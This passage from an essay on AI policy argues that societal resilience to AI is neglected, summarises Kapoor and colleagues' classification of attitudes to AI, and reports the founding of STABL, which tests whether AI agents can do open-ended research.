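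But the explanation is incomplete. Transparency rules would also fall mainly on companies, and Congress had not passed them. Money is not always the obstacle either. Choosing a lead institution costs almost nothing, yet Mengesha and colleagues found no British body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across government departments.

Resilience may also have too few advocates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues classify people by whether they take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the human and institutional obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people defend existing institutions by limiting the use of AI. Relatively few think both that AI will transform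 society and that institutions must change to cope with it. This classification is a simplification, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive progress and also want to reform institutions, but it helps explain why few people make resilience their main cause.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, to work on this neglected position. They doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts that AI will rapidly improve itself, but they don't ignore the possibility. One project tests whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which should give them some warning if their doubts are wrong.
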